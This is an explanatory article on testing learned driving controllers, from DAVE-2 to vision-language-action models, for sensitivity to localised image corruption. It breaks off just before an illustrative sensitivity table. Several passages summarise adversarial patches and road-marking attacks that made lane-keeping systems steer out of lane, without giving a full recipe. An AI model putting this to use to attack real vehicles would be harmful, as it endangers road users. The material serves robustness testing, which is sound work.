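# Can corrupting a small part of the camera image crash a learned driving controller?

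## Learned driving controllers and partial image corruption

A learned driving controller is a trained neural network, together with any rules around it, that turns camera frames into driving commands or a planned path. Training, more than hand-written code, determines which parts of the image affect the output. A change to a small part of the frame, such as dirt on the lens or a mark on the road, may therefore change the steering even when a human driver would not react. At worst the car crashes, meaning it hits something or leaves the road out of control. Testers should count lesser faults, such as lane departures and needless stops, separately.

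In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), a neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat from camera images along a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars jutting into the lane. The car completed all three runs with a clean windscreen but none with mud on it. Two of the muddy runs ended in oversteering and one in a collision, between 43% and 60% of the way along. The paper doesn't report how much of the frame the mud covered, and mud can hide a parked car as well as disturb a network. The test is therefore an example of a controller failing when its image is partly corrupted, but it doesn't show that a driver could have ignored the covered region.

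### From image to steering

The older, modular way to build a self-driving car uses separate programs for perception, localisation, planning and control. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty modules in six layers. Engineers choose what each module passes to the next, commonly a list of 3D boxes around nearby objects. If dirt in a corner of the image produces a phantom car, an engineer can find the false box in the log. The planner receives no information that the boxes leave out.

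An end-to-end controller maps a camera image to a command or path without hand-built perception stages. Tampuu and colleagues count the lack of this bottleneck as an advantage because, at night, such a network could detect a hidden car from its headlights reflecting off other objects. But if a reflection on a wall can change the steering, a smear on the lens that covers the same part of the wall can change it too.

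Some end-to-end controllers output a steering value for the next instant, often with throttle and brake. Others output waypoints, a list of positions that the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. A separate program, often a PID controller, then converts the waypoints into steering and throttle. A PID controller corrects the car in proportion to its present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the open-source entries to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for simulated driving, and finds a shift from direct commands towards waypoints. In two of the entries, NEAT and TCP, the car steers for the next GPS target if the waypoints point too far away from it. A corrupted frame could therefore change the network's output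 a lot while barely changing the steering, so a tester has to record both.

Most end-to-end controllers learn by imitation. A camera records while a person drives, and training adjusts the network's weights until its output for the recorded frames is close to what the person did. The known weakness is distribution shift. The network's errors can take the car to the edge of the road, but good drivers rarely stray there, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back.

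Reinforcement learning trains a controller without the recordings. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In the CarRacing game, the car loses 0.1 points per frame and earns 1000/N points for each of the N track tiles it reaches, according to Gymnasium's *Car Racing* page.

Neither method labels which pixels matter. Suppose the bottom left corner of every training frame shows the same clean piece of bonnet. The training error then doesn't depend on how the network would respond to a different corner, so nothing in training reduces that response.

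### The layers of DAVE-2

NVIDIA's steering network DAVE-2 is small enough to write out in full, and researchers still test its descendants, one of which was the network in the Passat. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained DAVE-2 to imitate human drivers, using recordings drawn from about 72 hours of driving. Its only output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. They chose the inverse because r becomes infinite on a straight road. Training minimised the mean squared difference between the network's 1/r and the driver's. To counter distribution shift, the team added frames shifted and rotated as though the car had drifted, each with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds.

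Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, which slide a set of small filters across their input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by the same set of weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The results form a new grid, called a feature map. *Off road obstacle avoidance through end to end learning*, the paper on DAVE-2's predecessor, defines the filters as "trainable, shift-invariant linear filters with local support". The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. With no padding at the edges, a filter of width k and stride s turns an input of width n into a map of width (n − k)/s + 1, rounded down.

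| Layer | Filter | Stride | Output (height × width × channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image (YUV colour) | – | – | 66 × 200 × 3 |
| Normalisation (fixed, not trained) | – | – | 66 × 200 × 3 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 31 × 98 × 24 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 14 × 47 × 36 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 5 × 22 × 48 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 3 × 20 × 64 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 × 18 × 64 |
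| Dense 1 | – | – | 100 |
| Dense 2 | – | – | 50 |
| Dense 3 | – | – | 10 |
| Steering command, 1/r | – | – | 1 |

These sizes give 252,219 trainable parameters and just under 27 million connections, close to the 250 thousand and 27 million that Bojarski and colleagues report.

In a dense (fully connected) layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before. The first dense layer of DAVE-2 therefore uses all 18 positions of the last feature map, with separate weights for each, so a disturbance at the leftmost position can affect the steering command through its own weights. Each position covers the part of the image in its receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect it. The designers meant the convolutions to extract features and the dense layers to steer, but they noted that end-to-end training does not cleanly separate the two jobs. Later papers, starting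 with *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017), call the network PilotNet.

The network usually receives only a crop of the camera frame. In the Passat, each frame measured 800 by 503 pixels, and the software cut 204 rows from the top and 35 from the bottom before the network received it. Dirt in the cut rows cannot affect the steering. A spot entirely within the remaining rows covers a larger share of the input than of the full frame, so a spot covering 2% of the frame covers 3.8% of the input.

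### Transformers and vision-language-action models

Newer controllers mostly plan waypoints, and many use transformers, networks built around self-attention. A transformer typically cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. It computes a weight for each pair of patches from their vectors, then replaces each vector with a weighted sum over all of them. Information can therefore cross the whole image in a single layer, whereas a convolution moves it only a few pixels. The weights also depend on the image, so a corrupted patch can alter how the network combines the clean ones. A CarRacing controller in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) uses self-attention to filter the image. It ranks the patches by the weight they receive and keeps the top ten. According to *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), only the coordinates of those ten reach the part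 of the controller that drives.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from a large network already trained on images and text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is the vision-language network and H is an action head that produces the driving output a. The head may output the path as text-like tokens, compute the coordinates directly, pick the best of several candidate paths, or refine a path step by step from random noise. Imitation remains a common way to train VLAs. *SteerVLA* (2026), for instance, trains its model to maximise the probability of the expert driver's actions, given the camera observation and the route command.

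Their inputs differ from DAVE-2's in a way that affects any test of partial corruption. AutoVLA, one of three such models examined in *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026), takes four frames from each of three cameras, the current frame and three from the previous 1.5 seconds. It also receives the car's speed and acceleration and a navigation command, and it outputs ten positions covering the next five seconds. Suppose dirt covers 10% of one camera's view. If it landed just before the current frame, it covers 10% of one image in twelve, or 0.8% of the visual input. After 1.5 seconds, it appears in four of the twelve images and covers 3.3% of the input. A test report that gives only "10% of the frame" doesn't specify how much of the model's visual input was corrupted.

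### Defining the corruption

A localised corruption is a change confined to a small, bounded region of the frame, with every other pixel left as it was. In symbols,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where x is the clean frame, x′ the corrupted one, m the mask, p the fill, and the dot multiplies pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the fill replaces the image, and where m is 0 the image stays. The size of the corruption is the share of pixels under the mask. The formula comes from Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, who used it against an image classifier. Their mask was a square of 42 by 42 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, about 2% of the area, and they put it near the corners so that it would be unlikely to cover the main object. On DAVE-2's input, 2% is a square of roughly 16 by 16 pixels.

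The fill can be flat grey, a photograph of mud or a pattern found by computer search. It can also depend on the frame. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) imitates lens occlusion by filling two to four ellipses with a heavily blurred copy of the same image. Droplets and thin films let some of the scene through, so their masks need values between 0 and 1. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) extends the LaVAN formula in this way. Size then becomes ambiguous, because a film with m = 0.3 over a fifth of the frame has an average mask value of 6% but alters 20% of the pixels. It is sensible to report the 20% as the size and the 0.3 separately as the opacity.

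Several published corruptions that sound local don't meet this definition. The glare in Guo and Song's benchmark brightens the dark parts of the whole frame as well as the area around the light. Their lens occlusion is a single blurred disc, but it covers 8% of the image at the lowest severity and 60% at the highest. The dirt simulation in *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) divides the image into a 10 by 10 grid and scatters patches in every cell. A crash under any of these might come from a general loss of image quality, so it would not show whether corrupting one small region can cause a crash.

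### Where the corruption sits and where it comes from

Dirt on a lens is frame-fixed, meaning it stays in the same place in the image as the car moves, so one mask works for every frame. A mark on the road or a poster on a wall is scene-fixed, and its mask has to change as the car approaches. An upright mark of width w at distance z spans about f·w/z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1000, a poster one metre wide spans 25 pixels at 40 metres and 100 pixels at 10 metres, so its area in the image grows sixteenfold. That approach takes a little over five seconds at 20 km/h, the speed of the Passat tests. Wong and colleagues compute how the patch appears in the image by locating its corners in three dimensions relative to the camera and projecting them onto the image.

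Corruptions also differ in origin. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists accidental failures in each component of a vehicle camera. Dirt, cracks and raindrops affect the lens, and dead pixels affect the sensor. Some other failures, such as an out-of-focus image or a stuck shutter, change the entire frame rather than part of it.

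An adversarial patch is a localised corruption whose pattern an attacker has optimised to cause the largest error. The attacker fixes the mask, fills it with trial pixels, computes how the network's output responds to each one, adjusts them to increase the error and repeats. This procedure requires the network's weights, which Wong and colleagues assume the attacker has. Other attacks don't need them. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials, to search for physical attacks on simulated end-to-end drivers.

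Accidental and optimised corruptions can each be fixed to the scene or to the camera frame. An oil stain on the road is accidental and scene-fixed, while a hostile sticker on the lens would be optimised and frame-fixed. The origin affects what a tester can conclude from a failure. Cameras get muddy in ordinary use, so a failure under mud could happen there too. A failure under an adversarial patch shows that a harmful pattern of that size exists, but is little help in estimating how often a car would meet anything like it.

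### Recorded frames and actual driving

An open-loop test runs the controller on recorded frames, so its output does not affect the next frame. The tester corrupts a frame and measures how much the output differs from the output on the clean frame, or from what the human driver did. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but no car can crash in one, so "collision rate" has a different meaning in an open-loop paper. Guo and Song check whether a car-sized box at each planned position overlaps the recorded position of a road user at that moment.

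In a closed-loop test, the controller drives in a simulator or a real car, and its errors change the next frame. A steering bias too slight to stand out on recorded frames can carry the car off the road over several seconds, while a good controller may recover from a large momentary error. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that open-loop error, measured on recorded frames, only moderately predicted failure on the street. They also ran hardware-in-the-loop tests, which replay recordings through the car's own computers. These check whether the software keeps up in real time, but the controller's errors still don't affect the next frame.

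A test that uses recorded video can still be closed-loop. Before its road trials, the DAVE-2 team warped each recorded frame to show the view from where the network's steering would have put the car, then passed the warped frame to the network. The network's errors therefore changed its next input, but the simulator reset the virtual car once it was more than a metre from the lane centre.

Three test environments recur in this research, and two of them, CARLA and CarRacing, are fully closed-loop. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving that renders new camera images as the car moves and includes other traffic and adjustable weather. CarRacing is a far simpler game in which the controller sees a random track from above in a 96 by 96 pixel image and sets steering, gas and brake. It has no other traffic, so a crash can only mean leaving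 the track. The bottom of the image shows the car's speed, steering position and other readings, so a patch placed there hides information that a controller may legitimately use.

The benchmark in *NAVSIM* (2024) can register a collision, which a plain comparison with the human driver cannot. It gives the controller real camera images once, takes a four-second path from it and simulates the car following that path while the other road users move as recorded. Because the controller never receives another image, a smear on the lens affects only one plan, and the benchmark cannot show whether the controller would have corrected itself or drifted further. Recent work sometimes adds a second benchmark for this reason. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) also uses HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real scenes in 3D and renders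 them again after each step.

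## Deciding what a human driver would ignore

A crash under a corrupted frame counts as the fault in question only if the corruption was a task-irrelevant change, one that leaves the right driving action the same and that a human driver would drive past undisturbed. A tester who settles this by eye, after watching the crash, can excuse or condemn almost any controller. It is better to choose a criterion beforehand. In rising order of strictness, a tester can use:

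1. The content criterion: the corruption hides nothing and mimics nothing that bears on the right action.
2. The survey criterion: people asked about the scene would not change what they do because of the corruption.
3. The driving criterion: people who drive from the corrupted frames drive as well as they do from clean ones.

The tester can apply the content criterion without human subjects. The tester lists everything in the frame that affects the right action, such as lane markings, road edges, other road users, signals and signs, and checks that the mask covers none of it. The list has to include places where a road user could appear, because a driver who can't see such a place should slow down. The tester then checks that the fill doesn't look like a marking, a vehicle or an obstacle.

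Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, built part of this check into their software. They designed an adversarial patch that looks like a dirty road repair and makes a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane. Wherever the patch covered a real lane line, they redrew the line. The dirt could only be grey, and the dirtied asphalt had to stay darker than the real lane lines. These rules protect only the lane markings. The patches in their main test were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and a driver might reasonably slow down for that much damaged-looking road.

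### Asking people what they would do

Sato and colleagues also surveyed 100 people about the patch. Even with the most visible dirt, fewer than 25% would have taken over the driving before the patch began to affect the car. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% would have taken over when the car was 2.5 seconds (50 metres at 72 km/h) from leaving its lane, about the same as for a clean repair patch.

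The participants were deciding whether to take over from an automated system, not how to steer. Someone who trusts the system may leave it on in front of a real hazard, and a nervous person may take over on a clean road. The comparison with a clean patch removes some of this problem, and the 25% figure would be hard to interpret without it. Sato and colleagues suggest that the public may not know that dirty patches can be a hazard. The survey is decent evidence that most people saw no need to act on the fainter dirt at that distance. It doesn't show whether they would have braked or steered around the patch if they had been driving, or what they would have done from closer up.

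A survey of what drivers would ignore should show people the same scene with and without the corruption, ask what they would do next (carry on, slow down, steer away or stop) and compare the answers. It also needs a fairly large sample, because even if none of 100 people would react, the true share of drivers who would could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. People also don't always do what they say they would, which is why a driving criterion is needed.

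### What people look at when they steer

Research on human steering gives some idea of which parts of the frame matter. Land and Lee (1994), in *Where we look when we steer*, recorded where a small number of drivers looked on a winding road. The drivers looked mostly at the tangent point, the apex of the inside edge of the bend. Kolff (2019), in *Investigating the Use of Visual Information in Lane Keeping Tasks*, gives the geometry that makes this point useful:

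C = 1/R ≈ θ²/(2d)

Here C is the curvature of the bend, R is its radius, d is the sideways distance from the driver to the inside edge, and θ is the angle in radians between the car's heading and the tangent point. A driver 1.5 metres from the edge who sees the tangent point 0.2 radians (11 degrees) to one side is entering a bend with a radius of about 75 metres. The driver can therefore judge how far to turn the wheel from a single angle.

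Later researchers doubted that drivers depend on the tangent point. *The role of gaze and road edge information during high-speed locomotion* (Kountouriotis, Floyd and colleagues, 2011) reviews their objections. People can steer across open ground, where there is no tangent point, and in one experiment drivers looked towards it only when taking a racing line close to the inside edge. Gaze recordings are also limited more generally, because drivers use peripheral vision, so a region that nobody looks at directly may still guide the steering.

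Hiding parts of the road is a more direct test. In *Which Parts of the Road Guide Steering*, Land and Horwood (1995) had three drivers, including themselves, steer at 61 km/h along a simulated road 3 metres wide, shown only as white edge lines on black. In most runs, a mask hid everything except one or two horizontal slits, each one degree high and between 1 and 10 degrees below the horizon. With the driver's eyes 1.1 metres above the road, the highest slit showed the road from about 31 to 63 metres ahead and the lowest from 6.2 to 6.9 metres.

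Land and Horwood measured the standard deviation of the car's sideways position, and divided its value with the full view by its value with the slits. A ratio of 1 means the drivers did as well through the slits as with the whole road visible. With one slit the ratio was always below 1, and it was highest when the slit was 5 to 6 degrees down. With two slits, one near and one far, it reached about 1. They concluded that drivers use the far road to judge curvature and the near road to hold their position in the lane, and that at lower speeds the near road is enough.

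The result was influential but has not held up well. The study had very few drivers, and its display refreshed only about seven times a second, which delays visual feedback and can make steering jerky. When later researchers compared 7.2 with 72 refreshes a second, the position of the slit mattered much less at the faster rate. Kolff also describes a replication in which adding a far slit made no difference.

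Kolff then repeated the experiment with twelve drivers at the same speed on a textured version of the road. A single slit at the top gave a ratio of 0.38, so the car's position varied 2.6 times as much as with the full view. A slit 5 to 7 degrees down came close to the full view, and the lowest slit gave about 0.7. Adding a far slit to a single near one didn't help, contrary to the original finding. The best results, with ratios close to 1, came from combining the lowest slit with a second slit 2 to 7 degrees down.

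Kolff's display covered 40 degrees from top to bottom, so two slits revealed only about 5% of it. Every driver got along the road in every condition, so people can evidently steer with most of the image missing. The other 95% may still matter to driving. The simulated road had no traffic, pedestrians or junctions, and the speed was fixed, so the drivers had only the road's shape to watch and could not slow down. They also drove the same road about a hundred times with the slits in place and may have learned some of it.

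### Information people use without needing it

A region of the image can also affect how a person steers even when the rest of the image is enough to steer by. Medical Xpress (2016) reports a University of Leeds experiment in which drivers used optic flow, the motion of the whole scene past the eyes, even though the road edges alone were enough. Covering a patch of roadside grass could therefore slightly change a person's steering even if every lane marking stayed visible.

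Kountouriotis and colleagues had nine people steer around simulated bends with one or both road edges faded or removed, and steering got worse as the edges faded. In a second experiment, participants had to look at the road centre or at points beyond its edges. The direction of their gaze biased their steering, and the bias grew when the edges were faint. The paper also reviews an earlier study in which people on a straight road drifted towards whatever they were looking at, even when the experimenters had reversed the steering wheel. So a bright blob that covers nothing important could still disturb human drivers by drawing their gaze, in which case it would meet the content criterion but fail the driving criterion.

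These experiments also suggest how to run a driving test with people. The ratio of standard deviations is a good basic measure, but Kolff found that drivers who saw the road only through a low slit could stay fairly accurate by moving the wheel much more. A tester who measured position alone would call those drivers undisturbed, so it makes sense to record wheel movement as well. The tester can use the variation between clean runs to decide in advance how large a difference counts as worse driving.

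Kolff discarded the first run in each condition so that drivers could get used to the slits. That is reasonable for studying steering, but a driver who meets a splash of mud on the road gets no practice run, and a controller with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice. The first run is therefore probably the most informative for the driving criterion.

### Some hard cases

Experienced drivers would probably not miss a blacked-out corner of sky. In a 1969 experiment described in a chapter of *Traffic Safety* (Science Serving Society, 2004), a beginner's gaze wandered well above the horizon, but after three months it was concentrated on the road ahead. However, the corner may not contain only sky for the whole drive. If a camera is 1.1 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1000 pixels, a traffic light 5 metres up appears 195 pixels above the horizon at 20 metres and 390 pixels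 above it at 10 metres. A light that was clear of the black corner can therefore move into it as the car approaches. The tester has to check the whole route, including hills and bends, before calling the corner irrelevant.

Mud over a place where a pedestrian could appear fails the content criterion, even if the clean frame shows that nobody is there. The controller doesn't get the clean frame, and a driver who can't see part of the pavement should slow down. Even a small patch of mud can hide a pedestrian. With the same camera, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers 25 by 85 pixels at 20 metres, which is about 0.5% of a frame the size of the Passat's. If the controller slows down with such mud in the frame, the tester shouldn't count it as a needless stop. The chance of a hidden pedestrian doesn't justify swerving into a wall that is in plain view, but even then the test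 is harder to interpret than one with the mud somewhere harmless.

A stray dark line on the road could be a tar seam, a tyre mark or the shadow of a cable. On a road with clear white markings, it usually meets the content criterion because it is darker than the asphalt, while lane lines are brighter. On an unmarked road, it could pass for the road's edge, or for a crack or a step if it runs across the lane. Given what Kountouriotis and colleagues found, I expect people to be most easily misled where the real edges are faint, so the survey should include such roads.

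A painted false lane fails the content criterion because it mimics what a driver is supposed to follow. Sato and colleagues describe how the company Tencent put white stickers on an unmarked road to make Tesla Autopilot follow a lane that didn't exist. A person might have followed it too. If the true lane is visible and people keep to it, a controller that follows the false one is worse than people at telling the two apart. That is a weakness, but it differs from reacting to something irrelevant. The same applies to false lanes drawn into the CarRacing game.

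Sun glare usually doesn't meet all three criteria either. A saturated area hides whatever is behind it, and strong glare often isn't localised. Human drivers squint, lower the visor and slow down, so glare does disturb them. However, a small lens reflection that stays in the sky may well meet all three.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

One objection to comparing the controller with a human driver is that people have advantages a camera lacks. They have two eyes, can move their heads, and know that the dirt is on the glass and not on the road. Driving from the image behind a dirty lens may therefore be a harder problem than any human driver faces.

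The geometry supports this. Suppose a spot of width w is on the windscreen at distance D from a driver whose eyes are e apart. At distance Z, the spot hides a strip of width wZ/D from each eye, and the two strips are e(Z − D)/D apart, measured from centre to centre. They overlap only if

w > e(1 − D/Z)

If a driver's eyes are 6 cm apart and 70 cm from the windscreen, a spot on the glass must be almost 6 cm wide to hide any point 20 metres ahead from both eyes at once. Moving the head 10 cm sideways also shifts the strip hidden from each eye by about 2.8 metres at that distance. A single fixed camera has neither advantage, and a much smaller spot close to its lens can block a large part of the view.

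Knowing about the dirt helps in a similar way. The dirt stays in the same place in the frame, so a person who sees the scene move behind it quickly works out what it is. A network like DAVE-2 receives one frame at a time, so it cannot use this motion. People may also steer partly from memory on familiar roads. Roessling and Fajen (2026) set out to test this in simulated driving in *Does spatial knowledge of road layout play a role*. Participants in a comparison with a controller should therefore drive roads that are new to them.

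How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to decide whether a controller can safely replace a driver, the right comparison is with a person sitting in the car, using both eyes and everything they know. The single camera is part of the system's design, so any crash it causes should count against the system.

To test whether the network makes poor use of its input, people should get the same input. The driving criterion therefore has them drive from a screen showing the controller's own frames, with the same crop, resolution and frame rate, so they can't see behind the dirt by using a second eye or turning their heads. The slit experiments worked this way, and the drivers still stayed on the road. The refresh-rate dispute is a reason for caution, though, because a slow display can make a corruption more harmful to people than it would be in a car. Comparing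 clean and corrupted runs on the same display doesn't fully remove that effect.

People watching a screen can still use motion to recognise dirt, so they aren't a perfect comparison for a single-frame network. A tester can make the comparison fairer by showing people single frames in random order and asking which way they would steer. If they answer correctly and the network doesn't, its error can't be due to lacking human eyes and head movements. If people also fail, the frames probably contain too little information, and a wiper or a second camera is likely to help more than retraining.

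## Choosing a corruption and moving it across recorded frames

A tester can corrupt each part of a recorded frame in turn to find where a small change affects the network's steering output. Each trial is one run of the network on one altered input, so the tester can try thousands of places and patterns that would be too slow or dangerous to try on a road. The results depend heavily on the corruption's type, size, position and duration, and on what fills the corrupted area.

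### Types of corruption

The catalogue by Ceccarelli and Secci is a good place to start for accidental corruptions. Their software reproduces camera failures in 130 configurations. Of these, 71 overlay marks on the image, including 36 of lens dirt, 16 of lens scratches and five of raindrops, as well as ice, condensation, flare and dead pixels. The other 59 change the whole frame, for example by blurring it.

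They applied every configuration to recorded street scenes and ran six object detectors on the results. They measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses cars or detects cars that aren't there. One detector, ResNet50, scored 88% on clean frames. With the raindrop images it scored between 21% and 87%, depending on which of the five they used. With the dirt images it never fell below 78%, and 500 scattered dead pixels lowered it only to 84%. Saying that a controller passed a rain test therefore means little unless the tester also says which rain image was used. The corruptions could also rank differently for a controller, because finding cars and steering are different tasks.

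The catalogue doesn't include the likelihood of each failure, because Ceccarelli and Secci had no data to estimate it. A tester can use the catalogue to choose which failures to try, but not to estimate how often a car would encounter them.

*Occluded nuScenes* provides formulas for making a corruption weaker or stronger. Its dirt model is

I′ = clip(I + α(M₀ + M₁ + M₂))

where I is the clean image, the three Ms are layers of dirt patches, α is the opacity, and clip keeps every value between 0 and 255. The three severity levels use α between 0.1 and 0.3. If the layers add up to 100 at some pixel, the dirt changes that pixel by 10 brightness levels at the lowest opacity and by 30 at the highest. The density of the patches also varies with severity, so a controller that fails only at the highest level may be reacting to stronger dirt or to more of it. It is better to vary one at a time. To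 make this dirt localised, a tester can keep the patches in one cell of the 10 by 10 grid and delete the rest, which limits the corruption to 1% of the image.

The scratch model uses the usual formula for a localised corruption, with a scratch texture as the fill and the texture's transparency values as the mask. The textures vary in severity but have no numerical grade, so a tester has to measure each scratch. Area alone is a poor measure, because a horizontal scratch three pixels thick across the Passat's cropped 800 by 264 pixel input covers only 1.1% of it but can cut through both lane lines.

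For more realistic mud, a tester can copy the method in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022). The researchers sprayed mud on a transparent film, held it over a lens and photographed a white background, moving and rotating the film between photographs to get different masks. They then cut out the mud and pasted it onto driving images. This keeps the outline of real mud, but not how mud glows when the sun is behind it.

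Simulated glare tends to spread further than it appears to. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* adds a bright spot whose strength at distance d from its centre is 255α·exp(−d²/2r²), with r between 150 and 300 pixels and α between 1 and 1.5. Even the smallest and faintest of these spots adds at least one brightness level out to

d = r√(2 ln 255) ≈ 3.3r ≈ 500 pixels

so it can reach across an entire 800-pixel frame. A tester who wants localised glare has to cut the spot off at a chosen radius.

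Adding or removing an object is another option. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) erased pedestrians from real frames and compared the paths that six driving models planned with and without them. One score covers only cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian already kept at least a metre clear of them. The score is exp(−D/0.5), where D is the average distance in metres between the two plans. Five models scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and SimLingo scored 0.44. A score of 0.84 means the plan moved by 9 cm on average, and 0.44 means it moved by 41 cm. Some of that movement may be reasonable, since a careful driver might slow down for a pedestrian just over a metre from the car's path. A parked bicycle behind a fence would be a cleaner test, because a driver would have little reason to react to it.

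### Size, place and duration

A sensible test starts with a small corruption and enlarges it until the output changes, recording the area actually altered each time. In Guo and Song's benchmark, the formula for the middle severity of lens occlusion gives 34% of the image, but the measured average was 28%, probably because part of the occluding disc often fell outside the frame. Resizing can also weaken a corruption. If software shrinks the Passat's 800 by 264 pixels to DAVE-2's 200 by 66, each input pixel combines 16 camera pixels, and averaging them would dilute a single dead pixel to a sixteenth of its strength.

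Guo and Song also tested whether the disc's position matters. They chose scenes with a road user in the car's path and put the same disc either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the frame. AutoVLA's plans collided in 16.1% of the scenes even with clean images, mostly because the model kept its speed and reached a car that the human driver had stopped behind. The rate rose to 20.9% with the disc over the road user and to 16.9% with it on the far side, and the second increase is small enough to be chance. Most of the harm therefore came from hiding the road user, which would disturb a human driver as well.

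But a corruption placed away from the hazard can still cause collisions. With glare on the far side of the frame, the collision rate of a second model, Qwen-Drive, rose by 2.8 percentage points from 2.4%. The abstract's statement that degradation away from the hazard "leaves the plan unchanged" is too broad. This glare altered about 96% of the pixels, so the result doesn't show that the model reacts to a small corrupted region either.

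On recorded frames, the duration of a corruption matters only if the controller uses more than one frame at a time. DAVE-2 handles each frame separately, so fifty muddy frames are fifty separate tests. AutoVLA's collision rate rose to 20.9% with strong glare over the road user in all four front-camera frames, and to 16.6% with the glare in only the latest frame. For a controller that uses several frames, the tester therefore has to decide whether the dirt has just landed or was already there, and corrupt the earlier frames in the second case.

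Video makes it easier to try corruptions of different durations. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides ten clean driving clips, each 128 frames or about 4.3 seconds long, and 60 corrupted versions of each. These cover 12 types of corruption, including lens occlusion and glare, at five severities. Each corrupted version lines up with the clean clip pixel by pixel, so the tester can compare the controller's output on the same moment with and without the corruption. The five severities correspond to strengths of 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. These steps are uneven, so it is better to plot results against the strengths than against the level numbers.

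### Why a black square isn't neutral

If a black square over a lane line changes the steering, the network has likely either lost information about the line or reacted to the square itself, a dark shape with four sharp edges that was probably rare in training. A change caused by the missing information is often reasonable, but a reaction to the square may be the fault the tester is looking for.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* how strong the second effect can be in image classifiers. They blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares in ordinary photographs and gave them to a convolutional network. The network labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares they removed. The crossword label makes some sense, because scattered black squares look like a crossword. Across many photographs, the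 network's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crosswords and cartons.

They also tested LIME, which hides parts of an image to find which ones matter to a network's answer, with eight fill colours. For the convolutional network, the regions that LIME ranked highest with one colour agreed with those from another colour little more than random choices would. A sensitivity map made with a single colour could be just as arbitrary. However, these experiments hid many squares at once and used classifiers, so one tile may affect a steering network much less.

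No single colour avoids the problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with any fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information, and that the pattern of removed pixels may even add some. *IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, compares several fills and the artefacts they leave. The same fills, together with texture copied from nearby, are useful for driving frames:

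| Fill | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Everything in the tile | A dark shape with sharp edges |
| Mean colour | Everything in the tile | A flat patch, usually with fainter edges |
| Strong blur | Fine detail, but not broad areas of light and dark | A soft area, like a film of water |
| Colours drawn at random from the frame | All shapes | A grainy texture |
| Texture copied from nearby | Any marking or object in the tile | A visible seam or a repeated pattern |
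| Inpainting (software fills the gap to match its surroundings) | Objects, and markings unless the software redraws them | Small errors or invented detail |

If the black, mean-colour and copied-texture fills all move the steering by about the same amount in the same direction, the likely cause is the lost line, because its absence is the main thing they have in common. If only the black fill moves the steering, the network is probably reacting to blackness. The tester can check this by putting the same black square on plain asphalt, where there is no marking to lose. Subtracting the steering change on plain asphalt from the change over the line would not reliably give the effect of the lost line, because the effects of the blackness and the lost line may interact.

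Transformers allow a more direct test of how losing information affects the output, because the tester can sometimes leave out an image patch and put nothing in its place. Jain and colleagues did this with a transformer classifier, which kept its original answers much better than the convolutional network did with blacked-out squares. But mud on a lens always puts something in the image, so a controller that works with a missing patch may still fail when the patch is muddy.

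### The sweep, step by step

A sweep moves one corruption across the frame and measures the output at every position:

1. Choose clean frames from straights, bends and different kinds of road, and set aside any on which the controller already steers badly.
2. Run the controller on a clean frame and record its steering, s(x), along with its planned path if it has one.
3. Fill one tile, leave every other pixel alone, and run the controller again.
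4. Record the change, Δ = s(x′) − s(x), with its sign.
5. Restore the tile, move to the next one and repeat until the whole frame is done.
6. Repeat the sweep with the other fills and on the other frames.

Colouring each tile by how much corrupting it changes the steering gives a sensitivity map. Averaging over many frames will find a corner that always matters a little, but can hide one that matters a lot on a few bends, so it is worth also mapping the largest changes. The direction of the changes is useful too, because if mud in one corner always turns the car left, the errors can build up from frame to frame, while errors that alternate in sign partly cancel.

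The Passat's input of 800 by 264 pixels divides into 20 columns and 6 rows of tiles, each 40 pixels wide and 44 high. Each of the 120 tiles covers 0.83% of the input. The changes below, in degrees of front-wheel angle, are invented to illustrate the method:

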